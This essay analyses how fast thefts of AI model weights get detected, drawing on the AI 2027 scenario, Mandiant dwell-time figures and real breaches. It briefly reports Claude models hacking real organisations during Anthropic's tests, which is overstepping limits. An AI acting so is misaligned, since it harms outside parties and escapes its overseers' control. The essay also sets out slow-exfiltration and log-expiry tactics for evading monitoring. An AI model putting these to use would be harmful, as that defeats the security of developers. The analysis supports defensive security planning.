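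Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon broke into hundreds of companies, including AT&T and Verizon, to collect phone records and intelligence on senior US officials, according to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026). American officials estimated in December 2024 that the campaign had lasted one to two years. T-Mobile did better than most, as its security team found the intruders in 2024 after months of searching for suspicious activity. Four of its members then went to a data centre and cut the cable of a compromised system.

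*US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that the US government heard in about 2022 that weak telecoms security had created a "perilous" situation. Like the players of Intelligence Rising, the government could know that an attack was possible without noticing one.

Detection may not shut an intruder out. The planners in *AI 2027* expect to get only one chance because OpenBrain will notice and lock them out. But another Chinese group, Volt Typhoon, built a second hacking network after a US crackdown (DiMolfetta, 2026, *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*). Researchers traced a three-year operation against government, defence and infrastructure networks. A House investigation found that three Chinese state-owned telecoms firms had kept equipment and data centre space in the US despite federal crackdowns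 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*). One AI company with a few data centres should be easier to lock down than a whole country's networks, so *AI 2027* could still be right about OpenBrain.

#### The industry's figures

The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers break-ins investigated by Mandiant, a security company that Google owns. Intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before. For espionage the median was 122 days. Intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a back door that attackers install on equipment where ordinary security software can't run, lasted 393 days on average.

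These delays would change *AI 2027* a great deal. If China stole Agent-2 on 1 February 2027 and OpenBrain took 122 days to notice, the company would find out in early June, by which time it would have had Agent-3 for three months. With a delay of 393 days, it would find out at the end of February 2028, months after the vote on Agent-4.

But Mandiant counts from the break-in, and a thief may spend months inside before copying anything. If the copying began on day 121, a victim that noticed the intruder on day 122 would be only a day late. The 122 days are therefore best read as a rough upper limit on the typical delay between an espionage theft and its detection.

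How quickly a theft is noticed also depends on the kind of thief. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, contrasts criminals, who want immediate impact, with spies, who try to stay inside undetected. The theft of Agent-2 is a state operation, but it moves at a criminal's pace and the copying takes less than two hours, so a quick alarm is less surprising than it would be in ordinary espionage.

In 52% of Mandiant's cases, the victim found the first evidence itself. An outsider told the victim in 34%, and the attackers did in 14%. Attackers who announce themselves usually want a ransom, and a state that has stolen a model has no reason to announce it. Excluding the cases where attackers told the victim, the outsiders' share rises to about 40%. Few outsiders apart from intelligence agencies would be able to notice the theft of an unreleased model.

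### Break-ins at AI developers

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging and took details about the design of its technology, but didn't reach the systems where the company builds and keeps its models. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI’s Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024) reports that executives told staff and the board about the breach in April 2023. The public learned of it from the *New York Times* in July 2024. OpenAI didn't tell the FBI either, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI never disclosed that hackers cracked its internal messaging system*, because the hacker had taken no customer or partner data.

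OpenAI evidently noticed this theft, but the government didn't learn of it from the company. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain calls the White House at once. A real developer would have more reason to report stolen weights than stolen forum posts, especially if it suspected a state, but the 2023 case shows that a company may not tell the government about a theft it has detected.

An insider at Google went unnoticed for longer. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) mentions the 2024 indictment of a former software engineer for taking AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. According to the indictment, he began uploading files to a personal account in May 2022, and Google didn't start investigating him until December 2023. He took documents, which are far smaller than weights. Dean thought Google was among the companies that might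 already be at SL3, the level meant to stop insiders.

The best recent evidence for quick detection comes from Anthropic. In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours, through outside software for sales, HR and IT. The agents reached salary details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that, according to Anthropic, they never reached source code or model weights. Anthropic also says that its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

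The word "some" means the monitoring may have missed other activity, and Anthropic hasn't said how long after the break-in the first warning came. Cathedral was also working within Anthropic's programme for outside researchers and planned to report what it found, so it had less reason to hide than a spy would. Anthropic presumably watches its weights more closely than its HR software. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* that, according to the company, Cathedral spent days attacking Anthropic's own software before giving up and turning to a supplier's.

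In both break-ins, the attackers reached staff messages but not weights. This fits Dean's view that secrets are much easier to steal than weights. He names Slack as one route.

### Distillation, which everyone noticed

*AI 2027* largely leaves out distillation. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale since at least late 2024, probably with their government's knowledge. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy. The companies allegedly collected billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and spread their requests over many cloud providers and resellers to avoid detection.

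American companies saw signs of this early. According to Just Security, Microsoft researchers noticed people with alleged links to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI in 2024. US developers described large-scale use of the practice in February 2026. In Senate testimony that April, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner cited the most detailed count, in which Anthropic reported more than 24,000 accounts and 16 million exchanges by three companies. She also noted that OpenAI and Google had reported such campaigns (Toner, 2026).

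Detection didn't stop distillation. The agencies say that Moonshot AI took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model, and that by mid-2026 Z.AI had collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5. Both American models came out long after the first warnings. OpenBrain can cut its outside connections after a theft, but a company that sells access to its model has to keep answering outside users. The agencies suggest that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers.

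The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, which can't be right because OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. The companies' own logs support the general accusation, though the companies also have a commercial interest in restricting their Chinese rivals.

Distillation is less likely than a hidden theft to mislead a developer about its lead, because the developer knows roughly what its rivals have been asking its models and can test the models they release. It can still underestimate a rival that keeps its best distilled model in-house.

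### What a record of discovered thefts leaves out

Every delay above comes from an operation that somebody discovered. If spies stole ten models, and the victims noticed five of the thefts within a month but never noticed the other five, the record would look the same as if only five thefts had taken place. The record therefore shows how long discovered thefts went unnoticed, but not what share of thefts are never discovered.

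Data on recent thefts are the most misleading. If half of all thefts came to light after one month and half after two years, a list made in December 2026 of that year's thefts would include only those discovered within a month. Security would seem to have improved even if nothing had changed. Victims also keep some cases secret, which makes public lists less complete. The OpenAI break-in, for example, would have been missing from any public list until July 2024.

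Mandiant's figures could also be biased in the other direction, overstating the usual delay for break-ins that victims do discover. Companies hire Mandiant when they have a serious problem, and a security team that stops an intruder within an hour may never need its help.

Some people draw conclusions about states from what weaker attackers can do. After the Cathedral affair, a Trump administration official told the *Washington Post* that if "a bunch of kids" could do this, the Chinese might not be far behind. When outsiders got unauthorised access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos in April 2026, a security expert told Fortune (2026) that China must already have breached it. Both cases are decent evidence that a state could get in but much weaker evidence that one has, and neither involved weights.

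Evidence from the attacker's side doesn't depend on the victim noticing. Examples include the decrypted messages that exposed Fuchs and tests in which the attacker reports what it did. Chowdhary mentions that in July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had hacked real organisations during the company's own tests. Three incidents are too few to show how often victims notice an intruder. Developers could get a much better estimate for their own weights by paying outsiders to try to copy a dummy file of the same size and counting how often the security team noticed.

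### Whether terabytes are easier to notice

People who expect the theft of weights to be detected sooner usually point to the weights' size. Most of the operations that stayed hidden for a long time took smaller data, such as phone records, emails and documents.

Large size has not always protected secret data, though. In 2009 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that hackers had copied several terabytes of design data on the F-35 fighter jet from defence contractors' networks. The hackers encrypted the data as it left, so investigators couldn't tell exactly what they had taken.

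A thief could also copy the weights slowly. Copying Agent-2's three terabytes over 122 days, Mandiant's median for espionage, would require less than 0.3 megabytes a second, which is roughly one video stream and well under the upload limit OpenBrain sets after the theft. If the company kept its logs for only 90 days, a common practice that Mandiant criticises, they would no longer cover the first month of copying by the end of that period.

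Dean also forecasts that the best model's file will grow from four terabytes at the end of 2025 to ten in April 2027, then shrink to five by December 2027 as more efficient methods let smaller models do the same work. At the same transfer speed, a thief would need half as long to steal five terabytes as ten.

The size of a transfer is less useful for detecting theft when insiders are involved. Dean assumes that about a thousand employees at a leading US developer worked with model weights as part of their daily research in late 2024. Large transfers between data centres are also routine, so a monitor has to distinguish theft from legitimate transfers, and the thief may be using the login of someone authorised to make them. AI could help either side. An AI monitor catches the thief in *AI 2027*, while Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that AI is making Chinese attacks harder to detect.

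The faster AI improves, the less a thief gains from copying a model slowly to avoid detection. In *AI 2027*, copying Agent-2 over 122 days would finish in June, three months after OpenBrain had replaced it, so China has good reason to take it in two hours and accept being detected. At the pace of 2023 to 2025, when the best public American models were seven months ahead on average, a model that took four months to copy would still have been about three months ahead of anything the thief had. A slow, quiet theft therefore makes most sense before AI speeds up research, after which it makes more sense to copy quickly and risk detection.
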